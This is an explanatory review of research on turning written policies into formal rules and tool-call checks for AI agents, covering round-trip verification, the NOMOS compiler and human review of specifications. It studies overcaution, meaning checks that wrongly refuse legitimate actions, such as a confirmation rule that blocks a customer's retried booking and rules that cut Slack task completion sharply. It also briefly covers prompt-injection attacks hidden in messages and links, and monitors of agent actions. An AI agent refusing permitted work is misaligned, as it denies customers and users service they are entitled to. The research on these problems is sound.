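The final percentages are hard to interpret because the product itself decides when a rewritten answer passes. It accepted only 23.6% of the rewritten ConditionalQA answers, and two language-model judges disputed some of those acceptances. The disputed answers made up about 10% of all the rewritten answers for the first judge and about 6% for the second. These disputes don't prove the product wrong, since the first judge had rejected two-thirds of the correct answers in the main test. On 14 questions that couldn't be answered from the documents, the product accepted one rewritten answer, while the four other methods accepted between nine and 14.

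Feedback from a solver can greatly improve a model's agreement with formal rules. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, asked a language model 65 questions about what a dialysis machine must do in a given state. Without feedback, 55.4% of its final answers passed the solver's check. Telling the model which requirements it had violated raised this to 80.0%, and adding a counterexample raised it to 98.5%. However, the same solver gave the feedback and scored the answers, so these figures measure only agreement with the formal rules. If a shop allows refunds on the thirtieth day but its formal rules contain Days(x) < 30, a chatbot that correctly offers a refund that day will receive a counterexample and may change its answer to a refusal.

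### Using disagreement to find ambiguous rules

Hall and Eiers also applied repeated translation to the rules themselves, where abstention is less of a problem because no customer is waiting. Their system, VERIMED, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 formalise each of 64 dialysis requirements five times, with the model's randomness increased so that different readings would appear. For each pair of formulas, the solver looked for a situation that one allowed and the other ruled out. Unlike Amazon's confidence score, this comparison checks both directions.

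Twelve of the 64 requirements (18.8%) produced formulas that disagreed. Two of them set air-detection thresholds for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min", so either threshold could apply at exactly 200. The solver found that value, and a language model used it to rewrite the requirements with explicit boundaries. After five rounds of clarification, all five formulas agreed for every requirement. (The paper also gives the initial agreement between pairs of formulas as 44%. This is hard to reconcile with 52 requirements on which all five agreed, since those alone would put it above 80%.)

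The final agreement shows that the model now reads each sentence consistently, but not that the manufacturer wanted the boundary where the model put it, so VERIMED presents the rewritten requirement to a user. Agreement at the start can also mislead. Hall and Eiers note that a language model tends to settle an ambiguity by choosing the most common reading. If the shop's owner meant 30 days from purchase but all five translations of the policy count from delivery, nothing will alert the owner to the mistake.

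### Translating a rule back into English

A round-trip check looks for meaning lost in translation. A model formalises a rule, translates the formula back into English, and formalises that English again. A solver then tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett applied the check to 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Between 44.7% and 67.1% of the rules passed, depending on the model and the area of law.

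A failure is often weak evidence against the original formula, because the fault may lie in the English version or the second formalisation. One of the researchers read 25 of the original formulas without knowing which had passed, and judged 13 of the 14 passing formulas and eight of the 11 failing ones faithful. The sample is tiny, but if it is representative, a designer who discards every failing formula will discard mostly faithful ones.

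Repair can recover many of these rules. When the two formulas differed, a model identified the faulty step and redid it, up to three times. Across both models and both areas of law, this raised the number of passing rules from 258 to 378 out of 453. A separate, smaller model compared each rule with its English back-translation. It classified the two as unrelated or contradictory for 15.1% of the passing rules, both before and after repair. By this rough measure, repair increased the number of passing rules without making them less reliable, unlike lowering the confidence threshold in Amazon's test.

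The 15.1% also shows that rules can pass without being faithful, though the smaller model makes its own mistakes on legal text. If the first formalisation drops the shop's exception for December orders, the English version will lack it, and so will the second formula, so the two formulas will match. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) likewise warns that a successful round trip is not always a reliable sign that the first translation was correct.

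Strict round-trip checks can reject almost every formula. *FOL-Proof* reports a test on 3,000 formulas written by language models, of which only 23.1% were correct. A checker that rejected every formula would have been accurate 76.9% of the time, and the stricter round-trip checks were only slightly more accurate. Two language models that judged the formulas directly erred the other way, accepting more than 96% of the correct formulas but rejecting only 4.8% and 10.5% of the incorrect ones.

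A designer can also skip the second formalisation and have a model compare the back-translation with the original sentence, as Palumbo and colleagues did for their airline rules. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested this on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements from programming and mathematics. The model that wrote the back-translation never saw the requirement, so it could not read the intended meaning into the formula. They scored each method by averaging the share of faithful statements it accepted and the share of faulty ones it rejected, so a checker that rejects everything gets only 50%.

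The method scored between 87.9% and 93.1% across four formal languages, compared with 79.6% to 84.0% for a single model that saw the requirement and the formula together. Part of the gain came from better instructions, since giving the single model a list of harmless rewrites and common faults raised its score to between 83.0% and 88.9%. Most of the remaining gain came from accepting more faithful statements. In Lean, the method wrongly rejected fewer faithful statements but wrongly accepted more faulty ones, as the share of faulty statements rejected fell from 95.9% to 88.4%.

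The benefit may not last as models improve. With the strongest judge tested, Gemini 3.7 Flash, a variant of the method scored within a point of the single model given the list. Amster and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison on Lean statements in which the round trip did clearly worse than a direct judge.

### Marking some answers as verified

A system can answer every question and mark which answers it has verified, so that people check only the rest. *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (Raza and Milic-Frayling, 2025) does this for logic puzzles by testing each formal constraint against concrete examples. For the clue that Stacy repairs no type of machine that Yolanda repairs, the language model might write one example that fits (Stacy repairs radios and Yolanda repairs televisions) and one that doesn't (both repair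 televisions). The solver checks that the formal constraint allows the first and forbids the second. An answer counts as verified only if every constraint passes and the program meets some general requirements on its form.

With GPT-4, the system verified between 21.7% and 75.2% of its answers on five sets of puzzles. The share was lowest on questions from a law school admission test, where 71.3% of all its answers were right, so most of its correct answers there went unverified. Every verified answer was right after Raza and Milic-Frayling corrected errors in the official labels. But the system verified only about 50 law school answers, so the true error rate among verified answers there could still be up to about 6%.

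Without semantic repair or varied randomness settings, the system verified about 11% of the law school answers. Retrying at several settings more than doubled that share. Using GPT-3.5, a weaker model, lowered the verified share. With it, the system verified nothing on two of the five sets and at most 16.2% of answers on the others, though about 97% of the answers it did verify were right. Raza and Milic-Frayling suggest trying a cheap model first and using an expensive one only when verification fails.

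The check has the model write a general constraint and a specific example. Because these are different tasks, the same mistake is less likely to appear in both than in two translations of one sentence, but it still can. GPT-3.5 once translated "Fiona is quiet" as its opposite in both the program and the example, and the solver found them consistent.

The examples may also fail to expose the fault. The shop's faulty condition Days(x) < 30 would pass if the model proposed sealed kettles returned on days 12 and 45. An example on day 30 would expose it, but only if the model that writes the example correctly counts day 30 as "within 30 days".

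## When formal rules block an agent's legitimate actions

Checking the translation catches some faulty rules, but others reach the running agent. A faulty rule can do more harm in a tool-call check than in a verdict on a single claim. The condition Days(x) < 30 hurts only customers who return goods on the thirtieth day, whereas a check that blocked the tool for looking up orders would stop the refund agent from helping anyone. Blocking an action that the written policy permits is a wrongful refusal. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) counted the faults that arise when a language model turns a policy into tool-call checks, and measured how much the finished checks hindered ordinary tasks.

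### Four passes from policy to checks

NOMOS produces rules that a small program applies to every tool call. Each rule includes a condition, the tools it applies to and the policy sentence it came from. Some rules block a call while the condition is true, and others block it until the condition is true. When a fact is missing, the first kind allows the call and the second blocks it, as with the hospital-records rules. NOMOS therefore uses the second kind for confirmation and authorisation.

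The rules come from a compiler that works in four passes:

1. **Parse.** An ordinary program splits the policy into clauses.
2. **Extract.** A language model proposes rules for each clause, choosing conditions from a fixed list. It does this five times.
3. **Resolve.** A program compares each proposed rule with the list of tools and their arguments, repairs or rejects rules that cannot work, and keeps those that most of the five attempts produced.
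4. **Materialise.** A program writes out the surviving rules with their source sentences, and records every repair and rejection.

Only the second pass uses a language model, and no pass uses a solver. While the agent runs, the checks take their facts from tool results and the customer's messages, so the agent can't satisfy a rule by claiming that the customer agreed. If a check blocks a call, the agent receives the rule and its policy sentence and can try something else.

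People still have to supply the vocabulary. For airline, retail and telecom customer service, it contains 34 conditions, such as "the cabin is basic economy", each with a program that tests it. It also records which tools can satisfy each condition and which arguments the condition reads. Yu and colleagues report that compiling the airline policy took 40 calls to a model on their own computers, but this leaves out the hours spent on the vocabulary. In the insurance experiment described earlier, most of the gain in accuracy came from repairing the vocabulary, so NOMOS may be automating the easier part of the work.

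### Rules that could never work

The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate each customer at the start of the conversation. The language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. The blocked tools included the two that find a customer's account, by email address or by name and postcode, which were the agent's only way to authenticate anyone. No retail conversation could have moved past authentication. NOMOS removed the two lookup tools from the rule and left the rest of it in place.

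The resolve pass found five kinds of structural defect:

| Defect in a proposed rule | Airline (79 proposed) | Retail (53 proposed) | What NOMOS does |
|---|---|---|---|
| It blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 | Removes that tool from the rule |
| It requires confirmation for merely looking something up | 5 | 0 | Limits the rule to tools that change records |
| It reads an argument that the tool lacks | 8 | 1 | Removes the tool, or rejects the rule if none is left |
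| It requires something that no tool can establish | 5 | 0 | Rejects the rule |
| It covers every tool, and the compiler cannot narrow it down | 11 | 2 | Rejects the rule |

One confirmation rule covered eight airline tools that only look things up or calculate, so the agent would have needed the customer's approval to check a flight's status. In another case, the model attached a travel insurance clause to the tool for changing flights, but that tool doesn't take the argument the clause's condition depends on.

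These defects affected 37% of the airline proposals and 13% of the retail ones. Only 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules survived, but most of the others were not faulty. The model had translated each policy five times, so 42 airline and 45 retail proposals were duplicates. NOMOS rejected 27 airline proposals and 3 retail ones, including a few that did not appear in enough of the five translations.

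To find out what the checks had prevented, Yu and colleagues switched them off for a separate set of proposals. Eight of the resulting 14 airline rules and three of the five retail rules could never work. With the checks on, every surviving rule could work. The checks were still needed with a stronger language model. When a frontier model translated the airline policy, it wrote a rule that blocked all 14 tools until the customer was authenticated, although the airline agent has no tool to authenticate customers.

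The deadlock checks examine each rule separately, so they can miss two rules that block each other. In the refund shop, one rule might forbid a return label until the warehouse has booked an inspection, and another might forbid booking an inspection until the label exists. Yu and colleagues built a pair of rules like this, and NOMOS loaded it without a warning.

### Replaying the rules on successful runs

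A rule can pass all of these checks and still have the wrong meaning. A telecom policy required agents to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". NOMOS compiled this into a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one.

Yu and colleagues caught the mistake with a replay test. They took recordings of an agent working without checks, selected the runs that the benchmark had scored as successful, and counted the calls each rule would have blocked. The telecom rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests, or 95.9%. The same condition also guarded the tool for resuming a phone line, where it would have blocked none of 44 calls. The right repair was therefore to remove the condition from the payment-request tool only, since deleting the whole rule would have removed a useful safeguard.

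Replaying only successful runs improves on the replay of the hospital-records rules described earlier, which couldn't distinguish strict enforcement from obstruction. A rule that would have refused nearly every call of one kind in successful runs is probably wrong.

The test is too coarse to catch much else. It flags a rule only if the rule refuses at least 90% of a tool's calls in successful runs, so a rule that wrongly refuses one call in ten would pass. Yu and colleagues set that threshold with the telecom rule in mind and had no second faulty rule to try it on. None of the airline or retail rules reached it, although the confirmation rule would have refused five of six new bookings in successful runs. The test also needs recordings of the agent doing the job unchecked. A shop launching a new agent won't have these unless it first runs the agent on simulated customers.

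### Fewer violations and fewer changes to bookings

Yu and colleagues tested the airline and retail rules on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which a language model simulates the customer and a program compares the final records with the correct ones. The agent, a fairly small open model called Gemma 4 26B, attempted 50 airline tasks five times each and 114 retail tasks four times each. They counted violations only among calls that change records, using a separate set of hand-written rules so that the evaluation did not depend on NOMOS.

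| | Calls that changed records | Violations | Calls without a violation | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, no checks | 353 | 234 (66.3%) | 119 | 39.2% |
| Airline, NOMOS | 116 | 3 (2.6%) | 113 | 47.6% |
| Retail, no checks | 611 | 188 (30.8%) | 423 | 52.4% |
| Retail, NOMOS | 582 | 40 (6.9%) | 542 | 50.2% |

The airline agent made only a third as many changes with the checks as without them. This looks like an agent that has stopped working, but the fourth column suggests otherwise: the number of calls without a violation hardly changed, and in retail it rose. (That column is the difference between the two before it.)

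However, the result depends on how one reads the clause in both policies that requires the customer to confirm before the agent changes a record. Under NOMOS and the hand-written rules, each "yes" approves only one change, so a customer who says "yes" to a plan to cancel two bookings has approved only the first cancellation. If one "yes" covers the whole plan, the violation rate for the unchecked airline agent falls from 66.3% to 36.8%. On this reading, about 223 of its calls were legitimate, compared with 113 under NOMOS, so the checks roughly halved the number of legitimate changes. The retail agent still made slightly more legitimate changes with the checks than without them.

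In one airline conversation, the strict reading blocked a legitimate booking. The customer confirmed the booking, but the booking call failed because of a formatting error. When the agent retried the same booking, NOMOS blocked it because the failed attempt had used up the confirmation. The agent then told the customer that it couldn't complete the booking and passed her to a human. Yu and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that an agent retrying on its own could drift away from what the customer approved. That is a real danger, but here the agent retried exactly what she had approved. It could have solved the problem by asking her to confirm again, but it didn't.

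Airline task success rose by 8.4 points in single runs, but the 95% interval was −1.2 to 18.0, so the gain could be chance. The gain in consistency is clearer, as the estimated chance of completing a task three times out of three rose from 23.0% to 37.0%. Yu and colleagues explain that a forbidden cancellation fails the task because it leaves the airline's records in the wrong state, so blocking it can turn a failure into a success.

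An agent can sometimes succeed without changing any records. When Yu and colleagues repeated the airline test with Llama 3.3 70B, the checks raised its success rate from 22.8% to 46.8%, or 117 of 250 runs. Yet the checked agent made only 28 changes to records in all 250 runs, so at least 89 of its successful runs changed nothing. Since each task had five runs, at least 18 of the 50 tasks must accept unchanged records as the right outcome. An agent that never changed a booking could therefore in principle complete 36% of the tasks, more than the unchecked Llama agent did, provided it told the customers what they needed to know. The benchmark rewards refusal often enough that a higher success rate is weak evidence that the checks don't block legitimate actions. Separate scores for the tasks that require a change would be more informative.

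The checks helped less on retail tasks, where violations often leave the final records correct. Of the unchecked agent's 239 successful retail runs, 52 contained a violation. If only runs without a violation count as successes, the checks raised retail success from 41.0% to 47.8%. If one "yes" counts as approval for a whole plan, that gain shrinks to 0.7 points. Just over half of the 40 remaining retail violations involved two clauses that NOMOS had never turned into rules.

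### Which refusals were wrong

Yu and colleagues also tried to judge the refusals by replaying the rules on the unchecked recordings and comparing each refusal with the hand-written rules. All 228 airline refusals and 153 of the 159 retail refusals matched the hand-written rules.

Agreement this high is only weak evidence that the rules are correct if both sets contain the same mistake, and they shared at least one. The airline policy states that "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", but another clause lets passengers change their cabin. NOMOS and the hand-written rules both blocked every use of the flight-changing tool on a basic economy booking, although the agent also needs that tool to upgrade a passenger's cabin without changing flights.

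Yu and colleagues found the fault through a second comparison, in which they showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 the full policy and every call that NOMOS refused in the successful runs, 43 in airline and 66 in retail. Claude judged that the policy permitted 57 of these 109 calls, in 48 cases because of the looser reading of confirmation. Of the other nine, the recordings showed that NOMOS was right to refuse six, and three were wrongful refusals of cabin upgrades. The researchers later found a fourth that Claude had missed.

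All 15 refusals by the basic economy rule in this sample blocked a change to the cabin only. The model classified 11 of those changes as breaking the policy on other grounds, such as how the agent presented the price, but the rule had not blocked them on those grounds. In this sample, the rule never did what its sentence describes. It had passed the structural checks and the replay test and agreed with the hand-written rules, but someone reading the two clauses side by side could have found the fault.

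Errors are harder to trace in checks that rely on a model's judgement. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (Suh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) has a vision-language model check each action that would change something on a computer. The check blocks the action when the model's probability for "no" reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces wrongful blocks but lets more bad actions through. Correcting a formal rule avoids that trade-off. For example, adding an exception for cabin upgrades to Ryanair's refund policy would end those wrongful refusals without allowing any forbidden flight changes.

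### What the checks cost on ordinary tasks

AgentDojo, the benchmark of banking, travel and office tasks, measures more directly how much checks reduce the legitimate work an agent completes. Yu and colleagues ran the Gemma agent on 16 banking tasks that contained no attack, three times each. It completed 79.2% of the runs without checks, 70.8% with NOMOS and 62.5% with Progent, which checks tool names and arguments against rules. In the version of Progent tested, a language model writes new rules for each request. Both systems greatly reduced successful attacks, NOMOS more than Progent.

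The percentages correspond to 38, 34 and 30 runs out of 48. With so few tasks, chance could explain the loss under NOMOS and the gap between NOMOS and Progent, but it would not easily explain the loss under Progent. NOMOS refused only three calls. Two were legitimate payments to an account number that appeared only in the bill, and the third was a refund that the agent was sending to the wrong account. NOMOS refused nothing in the other failed runs, so wrongful refusals account for at most about half of the 8.3-point loss.

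Two features of the test favour NOMOS. AgentDojo supplies no written policy, so Yu and colleagues wrote one, and they revised it after its confirmation clause blocked useful work in ordinary runs. They also ran the rival system, Progent, themselves. They quote Progent's own paper as reporting a drop of only about three points with generated rules, from 79.4% to 76.3%, though with a different model and set-up.

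The cost was much higher in some other settings:

| Ordinary tasks completed | No checks | NOMOS |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Banking | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Workspace (email, calendar and files) | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack (workplace messaging) | 90.5% | 14.3% |

Most of the difference comes from rules that let the agent act only on targets the user has named. A customer who books a hotel usually names it, but a Slack user might ask the agent to summarise an article that Bob posted and send the summary to the team, which requires opening a link the user never typed. An attacker who hides instructions in a message also gives the agent a link the user never typed. The rule blocks both links because it depends only on whether the user named the target.

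One of NOMOS's repairs caused much of the Slack loss. Before the repair, a rule against unknown recipients was attached to several tools that have no "recipient" argument, so it never applied to them. The agent completed 57.1% of its ordinary tasks, but some attacks succeeded. The repair gave the rule a broader condition that could be tested against those tools' arguments. This stopped the attacks but reduced completion to 14.3%, so a designer who measured only wrongful refusals would have preferred the broken rule.

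Palumbo and colleagues found similar drops in task completion with FORGE, their Datalog monitor, first called PCAS. On all 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks with GPT-4o, completion fell from 83.7% to 62.5% under rules that trace where the target of each action came from. It fell to 33.2% under stricter rules that block any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted text. Weighting NOMOS's four results by the number of tasks gives a fall from about 84% to 56%. The models and policies differ, so these figures don't show which system is better. But FORGE enforced both of its rule sets with the same engine, so the 29-point gap between them came entirely from the difference in rules.

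More evidence about a tool can also lead to more wrongful refusals. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) used logical rules to decide which third-party tools an agent may use at all. The test set contained eight harmless tools and eight that concealed malicious code. The rules classified 88% of them correctly using their descriptions, system calls and observed effects. Adding source code analysis revealed more dangerous behaviour, but the rules also rejected more harmless tools, because powerful tools look risky when judged by their code.

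### What other methods ask of people

NOMOS is one of several ways to build tool-call checks. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026), engineers write each check by hand. FORGE uses Datalog rules that people write themselves or obtain from a language model and then validate. *VeriGuard* (2025) generates code for a policy and proves that the code satisfies a formal contract. Zwerdling and colleagues (2025) generate code for each tool and test it. These descriptions of the last two systems come mainly from Yu and colleagues, whose work competes with both.

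| Method | Work for people | What it establishes before use |
|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | Write the code of every check and audit its refusals | Only what the engineers' own tests show |
| FORGE | Write the rules, or settle the problems that validation finds | Every requirement has a rule, and a model finds that they match |
| *VeriGuard* | Make sure that each contract matches the policy | The code satisfies the contract |
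| Zwerdling and colleagues | Write separate tests to score the result | The code passes tests that a model generated |
| NOMOS | Define the conditions and test programs | Each rule can work, and none refuses nearly every successful call |

Writing checks by hand does not prevent wrongful refusals. Reddy and colleagues wrote four small checks for the airline tasks in τ²-bench, which raised the success rate of GPT-4o mini from 29.6% to 42.0%. They repeated the test with new random seeds and found almost the same gain. They then compared each refusal with the correct solution to the task, counting a refusal as right if the solution also avoided the call. This audit covered the four checks and a fifth that they had left out of the main test:

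| Check | Refusals | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Is the booking eligible for cancellation? | 161 | 161 |
| Has the agent read the record before changing it? | 90 | 70 |
| Does the baggage change follow the allowance? | 42 | 2 |
| Does the change respect basic economy limits? | 18 | 15 |
| Does the number of passengers stay the same? | 9 | 9 |

The baggage check was wrong 40 times out of 42, even though people wrote it specifically for this policy. When Reddy and colleagues removed one check at a time, only removing the cancellation check lowered the success rate. Removing any other check raised it slightly, even the passenger check, which had never been wrong. These increases may be due to chance, but a correct refusal is also of little use if the agent can't recover from it. On one task, the agent kept running into the same refusal and failed all five attempts.

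Duplicate checks can cause harm too. The retail tools in τ²-bench already reject many forbidden changes. When Reddy and colleagues added their own checks, successful runs fell from 40 to 37 out of 64, largely because a bug blocked corrected calls that the tools would have accepted. A shop whose payment system already refuses late returns has little to gain from a second check on the date.

FORGE's results on τ²-bench show that the benefit also depends on the agent. Across three frontier models from late 2025 and early 2026, average success on airline tasks rose from 74.7% to 81.5% with checks. GPT-5.2 gained 14.5 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which had the highest score without checks, lost 1.5. Gemini's estimated chance of completing a task in all four attempts fell from 76% to 68%. An agent that seldom breaks the rules has less to gain from a check but is just as exposed to the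 check's mistakes. The difference for Gemini is small enough to be chance, however.

VeriGuard offers the strongest proof. Each contract states what must be true before and after the policy code runs, and a verifier for Python programs proves that the code satisfies it for every input. If the proof fails, the system uses the counterexample to revise the code. A language model still has to match the agent's data to the code's inputs at run time, so the verified code can receive false information.

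Proofs of this kind can also miss wrongful refusals. If a contract only limits which refunds the code may approve, code that refuses every refund satisfies it. The contract must therefore also require the code to approve every refund that meets the conditions.

Zwerdling and colleagues' generated tests have an advantage here because they include examples of both compliance with the policy and violations, so code that refused everything would fail. But examples cover only the cases that a person or model included. The system rewrites the code until it passes these tests, and a separate set of 61 hand-written tests scores the result. (According to a table caption in Yu and colleagues' paper, the hand-written tests drive the rewriting instead.)

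According to *PolicyGuard: A Dialogue-Grounded Sub-Agent Verifier* (2026), the generated code also can't check whether the customer confirmed, because it has no access to the conversation. This PolicyGuard, a different system from the contract reviewer of the same name, has a language model read the whole conversation before each change. In NOMOS, the confirmation rule accounted for 61% of airline refusals and 84% of retail refusals. Yu and colleagues built their own version of PolicyGuard, and its airline success rate of 47.2% was about the same as NOMOS's 47.6%. It needed 347 extra model calls over 250 runs, and the runs took 74% longer.

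### Stating what the rules must allow

Wrongful refusals are easier to catch if the designer states in advance which actions the rules must allow. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) does this for access-control policies written in Cedar. A "floor" is a set of requests that the finished policy must allow, and a "ceiling" limits what it may allow. In the paper's example, a musician shares an album online. The floor requires that band members be able to download any track that isn't under embargo, and the ceiling bars fans from downloading anything.

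A language model writes the policy, and a solver looks for a request that the policy refuses even though it falls inside a floor, a set of requests that must be allowed. If the solver finds one, the model uses it as a counterexample to loosen the policy. The system therefore treats a wrongful refusal as a failed check, just like a wrongful permission. In 178 of 200 test cases, the system's policy allowed exactly the same requests as an independently compiled reference policy, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policies directly.

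In the refund shop, a floor could require a refund for every unopened item returned on day 30 or earlier. The solver would then reject a policy that uses Days(x) < 30 and give a return on day 30 as the counterexample, even if nobody had written a test case for that day. In Vatsa and colleagues' system, a program calculates the floors from short formal conditions. A reviewer, who can be a person or another language model, must first approve each condition by comparing it with its source sentence. If the reviewer approves Days(x) < 30 as a translation of "within 30 days", the floor will only cover returns through day 29, and the solver will accept a policy that refuses a refund on day 30.

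## Whether people can check formal rules reliably

A solver can compare a policy with an approved rule, but it can't tell whether the reviewer should have approved the rule. Designers who have people check the rules rely on three premises:

- People can read formal rules.
- They notice where a rule departs from the written policy.
- Once they have corrected the rules, the rules behave as intended.

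If all three premises hold, a knowledge base that people have checked deserves trust. The best-studied premise is that people can read formal rules, and the results are discouraging.

### Predicting what a specification allows

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 adults to check specifications for a simulated game of capture the flag. The blue team has to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red agents, which never move. Each specification used signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, to restrict blue's movements. A formula can require, for example, that an agent stay away from red at every step up to step 20, or that it reach the flag at some step before step 15. Participants saw a map and a specification, then chose one of three answers: every plan that meets the specification wins, some of those plans lose, or no plan can meet it.

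Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points between them. Choosing at random among the three answers would average 33%, but answering "valid" every time would average 50%, because half the specifications were valid.

The participants also approved specifications more often than not, both valid ones and ones that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan, although a specification is valid only if every plan wins. In a safety check, wrongly approving a specification is worse than wrongly rejecting one, because the reviewer lets the fault through.

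Participants' confidence was little help in telling right answers from wrong ones, since they were only about a tenth of a standard deviation more confident when they were right. The 13 who described themselves as familiar with formal methods were very confident whether they were right or wrong. Familiarity correlated weakly with higher scores (rank correlation 0.28).

Translating the symbols into English did not solve the problem. Each specification appeared as a raw formula, indented English text or a decision tree, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats, although participants preferred the English. The specifications had only 17 to 49 symbols.

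Siu and colleagues looked for evidence behind the common claim that people can interpret formal specifications. They searched one database for papers on temporal logic from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 that made the claim. None had tested it on anyone other than the authors.

In a second paper titled *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) at the same laboratory tested a teaching method. They gave 55 people a similar game with only two answers, valid or invalid. Some participants had to draw example routes before answering. To call a specification valid, they had to draw three routes that obeyed it and won, and to call it invalid, one route that obeyed it and lost. A control group answered without drawing routes.

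Average accuracy was 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. The control group scored 62%, people who drew routes scored 66%, and people who also learned whether their routes obeyed the specification scored 67%. These differences were not significant, and drawing routes roughly doubled the time people took. With so few participants in each group, a modest benefit could have gone undetected. The earlier tendency to approve invalid specifications was not significant this time either, so it is less certain than the low accuracy.

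One participant described a better strategy of imagining that the robot wanted to be caught and asking whether the specification would stop it. A single losing route proves that a specification is unsafe, even if three other routes win.

### Misreading single formulas

Capture the flag requires planning as well as reading formulas, so some participants may have understood the formulas but misjudged the game. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) used no game and asked about short formulas in linear temporal logic, whose operators include "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". They collected likely misunderstandings from 90 students, then tested three further groups.

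| Share of answers that were wrong | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Translating English into a formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

The researchers had all used the logic before, and most worked on formal methods. (They answered only a random selection of the questions, so small differences between the groups mean little.)

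Many of the errors followed a pattern. In this logic, "the shop keeps the customer informed until it pays" requires the shop to pay eventually. Half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 who thought aloud missed that kind of requirement when translating formulas into English. People also wrongly added or left out "always". Suppose an agent is checked against the rule "if the customer has not confirmed, do not pay". Someone reading it in English would probably take it to apply throughout the conversation, but without an "always" in front, the formula applies only to the first moment, so the agent may pay without confirmation at any later step.

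Reading was much easier than writing for all three groups, and even the researchers failed at writing more than a quarter of the time. A reviewer who only approves or rejects rules therefore has an easier job than one who rewrites faulty ones in the logic.

### Comparing a rule with its sentence

Defenders of human checking can reply that these experiments underestimate how well people can check policy rules. The refund rule has only two conditions and an "if ... then", with no temporal operators. The reviewer's task is also easier, because she only has to decide whether Days(x) < 30 means the same as "within 30 days", not predict everything the rule allows.

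The reply is partly right, but people misread ordinary logic too. Siu and colleagues summarise earlier experiments with Z, a specification language based on set theory and standard logic. In one, students taking a course on specification correctly interpreted 79% of logical implications, which have the same "if ... then" form as the refund rule. In another, computer scientists trained in Z sometimes fell back on everyday reasoning, particularly when the formulas referred to real things, as policy rules nearly always do. A reviewer who knows that the shop refuses late returns may assume that the rule granting refunds also refuses them, though that rule covers only customers who qualify.

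Some agents' rules also depend on the order of events, such as a requirement to get confirmation before each change. Those rules raise the same difficulties with time that Greenman and colleagues found, even if the designer writes them without temporal operators.

To test the narrower task directly, researchers would plant known errors in formal rules, show people each rule beside its source sentence, and count the errors they found. *From Law to Gherkin* (2025) reports a study fairly close to this. Ten participants made 120 assessments of specifications that language models had written from food-safety regulations. The specifications were in Gherkin, a structured form of English that describes a situation, an event and the required result. Participants rated them highly, including for completeness, but pointed out omitted clauses and invented details in their comments. People can therefore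 notice such faults when they see a specification beside its source. However, the ratings don't measure how many faults they missed, and Gherkin is easier to read than a formula.

A reviewer who compares every stored rule with its sentence can still miss that the December exception has no rule. To find such an omission, she has to start from the policy and look for a rule that matches each requirement. *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* (2026) shows that people can make mistakes in this kind of check even when no formal logic is involved. The researchers read online shops' privacy policies to see whether they declared certain items, then compared their answers with a language model's, which revealed some of their own errors. They suggest that long texts cause readers to overlook items, and give the example of a policy with 5,930 words, about three times the average.

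Someone who knows the logic and can consult the policy can also misread the policy, as Yu and colleagues did when they wrote airline rules by hand. A reviewer who misread the basic economy clause in the same way would have approved their faulty rule even if she understood the formula.

### What can go wrong after a correction

Peer and Stabinger's gain from correcting their own insurance rules is the strongest evidence that corrections work, though some verdicts remained wrong. Rules written by people can also behave in ways their writers didn't intend, as the baggage check by Reddy and colleagues did.

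A correction can even be faithful to its sentence and break the knowledge base. Suppose a reviewer notices that the shop's December exception is missing and adds this rule:

> December(x) ∧ Unopened(x) ∧ Days(x) ≤ 60 → Refund(x)

The new rule matches the written policy exactly, but the old refusal rule still rejects anything returned after more than 30 days. For a sealed kettle ordered in December and returned on day 45, the rules now imply both that the shop owes a refund and that it doesn't. The reviewer also has to add an exception to the refusal rule, and she can see this only by working out what the two rules imply together. Reviewers can avoid the harder task of predicting consequences by comparing each rule with its own sentence, but only when the rules don't interact.

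The trust a check deserves depends on how often the reviewer approves faithful rules and how often she approves faulty ones. Suppose that eight of the shop's 80 rules are faulty, and that she approves 95% of the faithful rules and half of the faulty ones. She approves about 72 rules, of which four are faulty, so the share of faulty rules falls from 10% to about 5.5%. If she approved everything, perhaps because she was tired of approving rules, the share would stay at 10%, and the shop could still truthfully claim that a person had checked every rule.

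### A summary of what the rules permit

Designers can make rules easier to review by having a program work out their consequences. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) presents PolicySummarizer, which does this for policies that control access to files and services in the cloud. In these policies, as in Cedar, a denial overrides any permission. In one example, a musician's policy allows everyone to read every file, then denies access to all files except the songs and lyrics of one album, so a reader has to combine the statements to work out which files are public.

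PolicySummarizer first translates the policy into constraints and builds an automaton, a mathematical machine that accepts exactly the requests the policy allows. From this it derives a pattern describing the permitted files. The musician's pattern has more than 4,000 characters, so a language model shortens it, in this case to a single line that names the two groups of files. The program then counts how many possible file names the long and short patterns share. If the overlap falls below a threshold that the user sets, it discards the short version and shows the long one. The reader thus gets a simple summary only when the program has compared it with the actual policy. (The count covers names up to a fixed length.)

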